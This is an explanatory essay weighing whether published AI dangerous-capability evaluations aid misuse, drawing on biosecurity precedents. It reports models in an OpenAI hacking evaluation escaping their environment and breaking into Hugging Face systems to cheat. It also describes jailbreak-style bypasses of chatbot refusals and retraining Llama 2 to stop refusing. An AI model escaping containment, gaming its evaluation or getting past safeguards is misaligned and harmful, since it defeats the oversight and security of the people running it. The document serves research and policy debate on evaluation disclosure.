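# Whether Published AI Evaluation Methods and Results Help People Misuse AI

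## What evaluation reports contain and how information can cause harm

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as producing a dangerous virus or breaking into a company's network. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests and publish some of what they find. Their evaluation reports include research papers, blog posts and system cards, which developers release with new models to describe how they tested them. Publication lets outsiders check a developer's claims about safety, but people who want to misuse a model can read the reports too, and researchers disagree about how much the reports help them.

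*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates tests for dangerous capabilities from alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including persuasion and long-horizon planning, but the debate over publishing evaluations mostly concerns biology, chemistry and hacking.

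### Kinds of evaluation

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can give to different models, usually with automatic grading. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity group SecureBio, tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. A harmless question in the same style would describe a yeast culture that failed to grow and offer five possible fixes.

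In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and adjust their approach based on how the model responds. Suppose a developer has told a model to keep the ending of a detective novel secret. A red-teamer might claim to be the publisher, or ask for the plot one chapter at a time, and would write down which approach worked. The developer needs those notes to fix the model, but an attacker could use them too.

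An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with people who lack it on the same task. Researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks because they cannot do real weapons work for legal and safety reasons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. The tasks together modelled viral reverse genetics, the technique of rebuilding a virus from its genetic material. Access to a model did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks, though it modestly improved their intermediate progress.

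Results differ for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written and multiple-choice questions to ten people without a scientific background, and coding tasks to 47 people who had one and could program. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the results with those of the laboratory trial and reports that, in the computer study, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Whether a model helps therefore depends heavily on whether the task is done on a computer or in a laboratory. It also depends on when the study was done, since the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and stronger ones have come out since.

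Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability by placing it in a closed network, hiding a line of text on a protected machine, and checking whether the model retrieves it. Running such a test can itself cause harm. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the case. The harm came from running the evaluation and did not depend on OpenAI publishing anything.

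A safeguard test measures the protections around a model: its training to refuse, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of accounts. In the detective novel example, evaluators might send 200 differently worded requests for the ending and find that six succeed, a bypass rate of 3%. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, noted in its 2024 taxonomy of biological evaluations that evaluators run many of the other tests after a model's training but before they add safeguards. A capability score therefore often describes a version of the model that the public cannot use, while a bypass rate can describe the publicly available version.

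### What a report may disclose

The Forum's taxonomy came with a list of public documents on biological evaluations, which gives some idea of who publishes. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI produced nine of the eighteen entries. The British government's AI institute wrote one alone and another with its American counterpart. The rest came from research organisations such as RAND, SecureBio and FutureHouse and from individual researchers. The list stops at 2024, and the Forum did not claim that it was complete.

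A report on a dangerous capability evaluation may disclose some or all of the following:

- The threat that the evaluators had in mind: who the attacker is, and at which step of the harmful project a model might help.
- The tasks, sometimes with a sample question and answer, sometimes only as a one-line description.
- The scores, ideally next to those of human experts.
- The elicitation method, meaning how the evaluators got the model to show its full ability. This can involve careful prompting, further training, or scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts.
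- The name and exact version of the model, and which safeguards were active during the test.
- The bypass rates of those safeguards.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, includes most of these items. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a broader reporting scheme, also calls for evaluators to explain how they weighed openness against the risk of misuse when they chose what to leave out.

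Published reports fall well short of the checklist. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports, all from spring 2025, were among the most detailed of their time. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met in part or in full by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. For example, no report printed an example question or gave full details of its elicitation.

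Omissions of this kind can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio later ran the harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Anyone who read only OpenAI's figures, whether a safety researcher or a would-be attacker, would have wrongly thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

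### How true information can harm

The vocabulary for this problem comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, although that can also cause harm. Bostrom sorts hazards by the form in which the information spreads, and four of his six forms matter for evaluation reports.

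A data hazard is specific content that could cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Test questions can also be data hazards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats whose release was waiting on an information hazard review. Shevlane and colleagues add a danger specific to AI, which is that other people could use an evaluation dataset to train their own models in the skill it tests.

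An idea hazard can arise without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. He also observed that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to repeat it. If evaluators announce that a model has completed a step that specialists thought no machine could do, their report carries an idea hazard even if they redact every prompt.

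An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to information that is already public can cause harm. Someone who wants to do damage has many options, and a publication can shorten the search for one. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, collected summaries of writings on information hazards. According to one summary, people could have poisoned Tylenol capsules for years, but a run of poisonings began only after publicity. In evaluation reports, the obvious candidate for an attention hazard is a comparison that singles out the model with the most dangerous knowledge and the weakest safeguards. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, warns against drawing undue attention to such models.

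A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate. Bostrom had in mind bad role models and a firm's internal processes, which a competitor might copy, so the term fits evaluation reports a little loosely. The nearest match is a complete account of an elicitation procedure, including the order of steps, the tools and the number of retries, which a reader could follow on a similar model without understanding why it works. Shevlane and colleagues urge caution with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive to share.

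Hiding information also has risks. Bostrom wrote that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden information is valuable and try harder to find it. A conspicuous redaction in a system card could have that effect. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common the harms in his typology are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so the typology helps classify a report's contents but is not enough to decide whether to publish them.

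### Two kinds of uplift

Arguments about publication often run together two quantities. Model uplift is how much better a person does with an AI model than with the alternatives, usually internet search. The counterfactual uplift of a report is how much the report raises an attacker's chance of success above what it would have been without the report. As differences between probabilities:

Model uplift = P(success with the model and the internet) − P(success with the internet alone)

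Report uplift = P(success with the report and everything else the attacker would have had) − P(success with everything else alone)

The baselines differ because "everything else" in the second line may already include the model and whatever the attacker could learn by trying it.

Model uplift and report uplift can differ greatly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with the internet alone and a 6% chance with a certain model, so model uplift is four percentage points. If the attacker was going to use that model anyway, a report that merely confirms its strength adds nothing. Now suppose that half of all attackers would have chosen the model, the rest would have used no model, and the report raises the share of users to 60%. The average chance of success rises from 4% to 4.4%, so report uplift is 0.4 points. Steering attackers towards this model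 can add at most four points, which is the model's full uplift. A published elicitation method is not subject to that limit. If it raises the chance of success with the model from 6% to 9%, it adds three points even for attackers who were already using the model.

A dangerous model can therefore have a nearly harmless report. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the company's threshold for concern about weapons. Yet an attacker can do very little with Anthropic's description of one test in its report on the model. Reed and colleagues found that Anthropic described the test only as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps of weaponization, with no examples.

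Conversely, a report can be dangerous even when model uplift is zero. If a weak model fails every question on a test of hazardous knowledge, but the evaluators publish the questions with the experts' answers, readers can learn the hazardous information from those answers.

Both quantities vary with the person. CSIS pictures each actor on a ladder that already has some rungs, such as money, training, materials or staff, while AI supplies some of the missing ones. Similarly, a report may contain information that is new to an amateur but already known to a state laboratory. Nonlinear's summaries include two useful questions: how large an effect a piece of information could have, and how "counterfactually rare" it is, meaning how many people already know it or soon will. They also caution that people don't always know what anyone could look up.

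Uplift studies measure only the effect of having access to a model. Hong and colleagues varied whether novices had a model, but not whether they had read an evaluation report. A large effect in such a study is evidence about the model, but by itself gives little evidence about whether publishing the result helped anyone misuse it. Much of the dispute is therefore about the effect of publication, which these experiments were not designed to measure and about which people make different assumptions.

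Some people want to withhold evaluation information because they think that methods, comparisons and sometimes even results help attackers in ways that can't be undone. Others want to publish it because they think the reports add almost nothing to what attackers can read or test for themselves, and that secrecy hurts defenders more. A third group wants to decide item by item, sharing broad findings widely and keeping the most sensitive details among trusted bodies. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported this third approach.

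## The case that evaluation reports help attackers

The cautious view of publishing evaluations comes mostly from biosecurity, where researchers were debating dangerous papers long before AI models were tested on virology. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) set out much of the reasoning in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, which is about biology papers, not AI. They wanted researchers to release information in whatever way helps defenders most and attackers least, which did not always mean secrecy.

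Some biosecurity funders are warier. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, advised applicants against "threat assessment", which means investigating how someone could cause a biological catastrophe, because "the harms outweigh the benefits in most cases". NTI (2026), a nonprofit working on nuclear and biological threats, tells funders to consider information hazards as well as laboratory accidents when they review proposals. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, ask newcomers to the field to discuss well-known historical cases rather than brainstorm new ways of causing harm. Dangerous capability evaluations are in some tension with this advice, because evaluators have to imagine an attack before they can test whether a model would help with it.

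### The premises

An evaluator can release a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* quotes Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher, making this point about a dispute over bird flu research: "You can't unring a bell." Lewis and colleagues write that information can also become more hazardous over time, for instance when a technique it depends on gets much cheaper. Similarly, a method that gets little out of today's model might get a great deal out of a later one.

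Even information that will come out anyway may be worth delaying. Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a new weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody mentions it, others will discover it in ten years, and the world will be exposed to it for 20 of the 30 years. Publishing it today raises the exposure to 30 years, so the design's contribution rises by half, from 5% to 7.5% of the original risk. On these assumptions the total risk grows by 2.5%, so a 10% risk would become 10.25%, though Bakerlee and Alexanian describe the increase as 2.5 percentage points. The smaller increase is still a lot if the catastrophe could kill millions of people. However, the calculation leaves out any defences people would build because they learned of the threat earlier.

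Another premise is that harmless pieces of information can add up to something harmful. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece is less hazardous when many others are still unknown, and the pieces hardest to discover are the most hazardous. The danger of a disclosure therefore depends on what everyone else has published. One group might describe its test tasks, another its elicitation method, and a third which models have weak safeguards. Each report could pass its own review without anyone considering what a reader could do with all three.

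Attackers may also lack direction more than they lack facts. According to Lewis and colleagues, a few highly skilled attackers would probably find an easy insight themselves, so sharing it adds little risk, but if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them would never find even an easy insight alone. Attackers can also take direction from public concern. Japan took the Geneva Protocol's condemnation of biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought them useful, and went on to develop and use them. Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme drew on published biomedical research, according to RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025).

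The expected harm from publishing may depend almost entirely on a few very bad outcomes. Suppose a report would save ten lives by improving safeguards, but has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that kills 100 million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, so the evaluator should withhold the report. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected loss is one life and the evaluator should publish. No experiment could tell these two probabilities apart. Lewis and colleagues think such uncertainty usually calls for caution, because underestimating a hazard is worse than overestimating it. But they also say that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable, and a good evaluation report provides it.

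The last premise is that a harmful result is more likely to be published when more groups are able to publish it. Suppose 25 groups independently discover a result that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. With five groups, it is about 23%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Everyone may mean well, but the group most optimistic about publishing decides for all the others. Bakerlee and Alexanian therefore ask people to consult others before they act.

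The unilateralist's curse plausibly applies to AI, since companies, government institutes and independent groups often test the same models, and anyone can test an open-weight one. But evaluators read each other's work and often make the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one misjudges a result is lower than the calculation suggests. The calculation also assumes that publication is harmful. If a result would do more good than harm, the most optimistic group helps by publishing what the others wrongly withheld.

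### How a report might reach an attacker

These premises suggest four ways in which an evaluation report could help someone misuse a model:

- A list of tasks that the model failed could show attackers where they need human expertise.
- An account of the elicitation method could help readers get more out of a similar model.
- An announcement that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability could prompt people to try it.
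- A bypass rate could tell attackers which safeguards are weak and how persistent they need to be.

Someone can accept the premises without thinking that these effects are large. Bakerlee and Alexanian, who are cautious about most discussion of biological threats, wrote that the published AI red-teaming they knew of by March 2024 seemed "fairly responsible". It had mostly examined whether models make known kinds of attack easier, and it could directly improve security, for example by causing a developer to strengthen its safeguards. They were more worried about information on whether language models can come up with new kinds of biological weapon. Their judgement is more than two years old and covered much weaker models.

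### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between humans. In 2011 two teams produced altered flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee, to review both papers.

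The board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced this nonbinding advice and said the government was working on a way to give the full details to people who legitimately needed them. The vote was unanimous, according to the review *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, told *Nature* that he had been very uncomfortable with redaction at first. He changed his mind because the work seemed too easy to repeat, and he did not want to "put a recipe out there".

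In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority now believed none of the viruses described was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature, and they feared that redaction would damage cooperation with other countries. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses looked as dangerous as the natural strain, and doubted that existing surveillance systems could make much use of the information soon.

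The board's preferred compromise, selective sharing, had become impractical. Scientific American reports that the director of the National Institutes of Health told members it couldn't be set up quickly because of export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws. Ken Berns, another board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to take on the job. The members therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Several said afterwards that they would have preferred controlled access, so their vote is weak evidence that the details were safe to print.

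*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012. *Science* later published Fouchier's and removed the subscription requirement for that issue, according to the blog emptywheel. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* reported that Fouchier had confirmed his paper would include the full genetic sequence of his strain. The board set one limit, asking him not to add anything that would let others build a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

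The dispute partly supports the cautious view, because a board of specialists had agreed that a finding could be worth announcing even though its methods were too dangerous to print. It also shows that a late attempt at secrecy can backfire. The argument over redaction spread to newspapers and blogs around the world, and Lewis and colleagues warn that attackers can learn from such publicity which approaches experts consider dangerous. AI evaluators can avoid some of this by deciding what they will withhold, and who will receive it, before they run a test.

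### The toxic-molecule paper of 2022

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) withheld much more in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They took a small company's model for designing medicines and directed it towards toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates. These included known chemical weapons and new structures that the researchers' software predicted to be even more toxic, according to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so it did not show whether the new ones would be as toxic as predicted.

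The researchers left operational details out of the paper and kept the results and their knowledge of dangerous compounds "under lock and key", a phrase quoted in the blog post *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*. This withheld what Bostrom calls a data hazard, but the paper still released an idea hazard, since anyone could now read that a model built to find medicines would also generate poisons.

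This leaves the paper open to the complaint that it spread the idea it warned about. The researchers' own account gives the complaint some weight. Their company was invited to speak on how people might misuse its technology, and they wrote that the thought "had never previously struck us" (quoted in the forum post *it's about ethics in drug discovery*, 2022). If specialists who worked with these models had not thought of it, some people with bad intentions probably hadn't either.

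The same story is also a good argument for publishing, because chemists who have never considered misuse cannot guard against it. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author, hoped the work would be a "springboard for policy development", as she said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. A private warning would have carried less risk. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, who catalogued the ways sharing biological information can go wrong, note that for some ideas, telling one key researcher can bring almost all the benefit of sharing. But Urbina and colleagues wanted to change the habits of a whole field, which they could not have warned privately.

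Some critics thought the danger was exaggerated. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. If he is right, the paper he criticized gave attackers very little, but its warning was also less urgent than it seemed. By 2024, Bakerlee and Alexanian were listing the experiment among topics newcomers could safely discuss because it was already well known.

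### Relman's test of a chatbot

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, was one of the six board members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. In 2025 he had to decide how much to reveal about a finding of his own. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release, and the chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resistant to treatment and how to attack the public with it. Relman described the episode in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). He asked the newspaper to leave out the name of the pathogen and other specifics for fear of inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

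Readers have only Relman's account, so they cannot tell whether the plan would have worked or whether an internet search would have turned up the same material. This matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said that the conversations shared with the newspaper lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Outsiders also cannot check Relman's statement that the company added some safeguards after his test, or his view that they were insufficient.

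Other experts can check a claim without the public seeing the evidence, which partly answers the objection. The New York Times showed the transcripts it had collected to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity, and one of them called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". The article does not say whether Relman's conversation was among them, so this supports expert review as a method more than it supports his particular claim. Most readers lose little by not knowing the pathogen, because they could not have judged the plan anyway. Without the chatbot's name, however, nobody outside the company can repeat the test on the released version or hold the company to its promises. Much of the objection is therefore to the confidentiality agreement, which protected the company whether or not it also protected the public.

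Relman was most disturbed that the chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". This is close to the kind of result that Bakerlee and Alexanian thought most sensitive, because the model supplied ideas that the user had not. But if models provide information that users did not know to ask for, attackers have less need of published reports to learn where to look.

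## The case that evaluation reports add little to what attackers can already find

The open view holds that evaluation reports give attackers almost nothing new. Most of the best-known arguments for it come from other debates, such as whether developers should release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, or whether test results speed up AI development. These arguments apply only partly to evaluation reports.

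### Information that is already public

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what already exists. A model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but if the same information is on the internet, the answer alone doesn't show that the model made anyone more dangerous. They checked seven studies of misuse against this standard and found the analysis incomplete in six because evidence was missing. They did not claim that the risk was low everywhere, and thought it was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, for example.

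The most pointed version of the argument came from an anonymous blogger, 1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*. A policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI had argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, and 1a3orn followed up every source it cited on biological weapons. 1a3orn asked whether models provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and whether lack of that information is what stops people from making weapons.

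Much of the evidence traces back to one classroom exercise at MIT, which Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them. No group tried the task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots added beyond what a search engine would provide.

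A follow-up, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), had the same gap. Seventeen people tried to work out how to obtain a historical influenza virus, using the open-weight model Llama 2 and a copy retrained to stop refusing. Nobody produced a workable plan in one to three hours, though one person came close. Gopal and colleagues answered that models matter even when every fact is available elsewhere, because they help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. 1a3orn replied that if search engines had arrived only in 2020, researchers could have written the same paper about Google.

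Several commenters on *Propaganda or Science* agreed that the comparison was missing but objected that the policy paper was about future models and had not proposed banning current ones. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to that difference.

Other experiments did include an internet-only group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from adding a model to internet access. Those models are long out of date, and in the 2026 computer-based study described earlier, novices did far better with a model than with the internet alone. 1a3orn was right about the evidence available in 2023, but showing that information is online no longer shows that a model adds nothing.

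A report that describes a task from a published laboratory manual gives attackers little that the manual didn't. A report could still help them by sorting facts that were public but scattered. Thousands of bread recipes are free online, but a professional's list of the six that work, with notes on where beginners usually go wrong, would save a novice months. In the forum thread *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant*, one commenter guessed that most terrorists are not very competent or creative, so better collections of public information could make them more dangerous.

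Gopal and colleagues drew up a checklist of the key information from public sources, then redacted it from their paper because some of the routes might not be obvious. A report can therefore help an attacker by picking out the useful facts, even if none of them are new. If the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined are typical, current reports seem to do little of this, because none of the three printed any example questions.

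Attackers can also ask a model to gather and sort information for them. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer, for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting information already synthesized and hunting for the pieces. He was explaining why models are worrying, but his point also makes evaluation reports less worrying, because an attacker who can get a sorted list from a chatbot has less use for one in a system card.

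This reply is strongest for attackers who can judge the list's quality. Gopal's participants wasted considerable time on invented references and false claims that an expert would have ignored. Newer models are more accurate, but a novice still can't easily tell a correct list from one that only looks correct, and a well-guarded model may refuse to write it. An answer key checked by experts would therefore still be of some use to an attacker, while a general description of the subject probably would not.

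### Testing the model directly

Textbooks don't show how well a particular model performs a particular task. For that information, the open view depends on attackers being able to test models themselves, and simple tests are easy. When chatbots refused to help the three groups in the MIT exercise, two of the groups got past the refusals with tricks they had found by searching the web. Refusals are even easier to overcome in open-weight models. According to Gopal and colleagues, retraining Llama 2 to stop refusing cost about $200.

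An attacker can also switch between models. In June 2026 the Trump administration cracked down on Anthropic in a dispute over its new model, Fable 5. Security leaders responded in a letter that people could get the same capability from several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, as Axios reported in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). If they were right, hiding that Fable 5 had this capability would have given very little protection.

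Testing a model takes an attacker time, and a developer that monitors accounts may notice, whereas anyone can read a published score in private. Evaluators may also have spent weeks on a model with expert help, special software and a version without safeguards. An attacker can quickly learn whether a chatbot will answer a question, but would find it much harder to learn what the model can do after that extra work. The argument that reports add little is therefore stronger for simple scores than for results that took specialists a long time to obtain.

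### Skill and materials

Reading about the science is only an early part of a biological attack. Peppin and colleagues point out that an attacker also needs equipment, materials and skills that are learned through practice and hard to write down. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. 1a3orn similarly argues that the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is getting refined uranium, not learning the physics. The 2026 laboratory trial, in which a model did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks, is consistent with the view that information is not the main obstacle.

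1a3orn gives an example in which lack of knowledge accounts for 0.1% of the difficulty of making a weapon, so removing it would barely matter. But an attacker has to get through every stage, so the difficulties can't be treated as shares of a total. If someone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing the physical work and a 50% chance of getting the information right, their overall chance of success is 0.05%. Perfect information would double it to 0.1%.

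The need for physical work keeps the increase in the chance of a successful attack small in absolute terms, but doubling that chance still matters if an attack could kill millions of people. The argument is also much weaker for hacking, which needs no laboratory.

### Hidden methods and secret evidence

Computer security specialists have long held that a defence should keep working after attackers learn how it works, since secrets tend to leak. A filter that blocks harmful requests only until people learn a phrasing that gets past it is already a poor filter, and publishing the phrasing pressures the developer to fix it.

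This is a good principle for designing safeguards, but no developer fully meets it. Anthropic has argued that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant, so it tries to make bypasses narrow or very hard to find, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). If a safeguard works by making attacks hard, publishing a method makes them easier until the developer responds.

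Secrecy also makes claims of danger hard to check. 1a3orn thought the best evidence in the policy paper came from Anthropic, which wrote in 2023 that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. The company concluded that models without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone, and that the effect was small but growing. Outsiders couldn't see the data, and they didn't know what "small" meant or whether the experts had spent as long looking for the same material online. 1a3orn called this "more than zero evidence" but too little to base policy on. The research group Epoch AI has also found the companies' biological tests opaque.

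In the dispute over Fable 5, anyone who had not seen Amazon's findings about the model also had to decide whom to believe. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said she had seen a copy. By her account, the findings described prompts meant for defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation of the model.

Some critics suspect that alarming claims serve commercial or political ends. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted a large cyberattack in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its models. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, has also accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation, according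 to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport says he would for now almost entirely discount what AI companies claim about their own models.

Critics can have interests too. Meta, for example, had released open models. 1a3orn observed that Open Philanthropy had funded many of the people behind the papers on biological risk. One commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute behind a paper 1a3orn cited for the opposite view, that knowledge is not the main obstacle. A study's funding is a reason to check it but doesn't show whether it is right, and outsiders can check it only if they, or experts they trust, can see the evidence.

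### Christiano's argument for sharing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a broader case for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a group he had helped start that tested language models for catastrophic risks. He wanted the group to share its tasks, results and assessments of what models do well and badly. The group had just published an account of its work on GPT-4 and Claude without transcripts or details of the software it had built around the models, and he thought it should eventually reveal considerably more.

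The main downside he weighed was faster AI development, and the danger he mostly had in mind was AI systems taking control from people. He did not estimate how much publication would help criminals or terrorists. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the downsides. He argued that developers who underestimate their models spend too little on precautions, and that governments are more likely to act when the evidence is clear.

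Christiano also argued that publication mostly informs outsiders, because the people driving AI progress already understand the models well. This helps his case when the worry is faster development, since the outsiders include officials who might regulate it. It helps much less with misuse, because amateur attackers are outsiders too, so his five-to-ten ratio can't be applied there. He also argued that withholding is not automatically safe, since keeping people ignorant of what models can do might lead to catastrophe. That point applies to both problems, so evaluators have to compare the risk of publishing with the risk of withholding.

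### Estimating the expected harm

A simple formula gives the cost side of that comparison:

Expected added successes = N × r × Δq

Here N is the number of capable would-be attackers, r is the share of them who find and use the report, and Δq is the average rise in those readers' chance of success. The inputs below are invented.

| | N | r | Δq | Expected added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open view | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
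| Cautious view | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

The cautious answer is 500 times larger, although no input differs by more than a factor of ten. Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree completely about publication because they use different inputs.

The evidence leaves a wide range of possible values for the inputs, including N. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Evidently very few people with the skills want to use them this way. If one in 10,000 of the 30,000 people in Peppin's estimate did, N would be three. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will give many malicious people an ability they now lack, which could make N far higher.

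The value of r is hard to observe because attackers seldom disclose what they have read, and experiments can't measure a Δq this small. If a report raised each reader's chance of success from 0.2% to 0.3%, an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, whereas OpenAI's study had 100 people in total.

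The formula also leaves out anyone who decides to attack because of the report. Any such people would increase N, so the expected harm would be higher than shown in the table.

The result still has to be multiplied by the harm of a successful attack. If each success killed 10,000 people on average, the expected deaths would be 10 with the open view's inputs and 5,000 with the cautious view's. Either number would be too high for a report that did no good, but could be acceptable if the report prevented more deaths than it caused.

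Suppose each would-be attacker starts with a 0.2% chance of success, and publishing the report leads developers to improve their safeguards enough to cut that chance by a tenth. On the open view's inputs, with 100 attackers, the improvement prevents 0.02 successes, which is 20 times the 0.001 that the report adds, so developers should publish. On the cautious view's inputs, with 1,000 attackers, the improvement prevents 0.2 successes, less than the 0.5 that the report adds, so they should not publish.

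In this example, N and the harm per attack multiply both the harm from publishing and the benefit, so neither affects which is larger. Publishing does more harm than good if r × Δq is greater than 0.0002, the amount by which better safeguards lower each attacker's chance of success. The number of terrorists and the deadliness of a virus therefore don't determine whether to publish when the main benefit is preventing the same attacks. They matter more when the benefit is of another kind, such as faster research, because they then increase only the harm.

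## The case for deciding item by item what to publish

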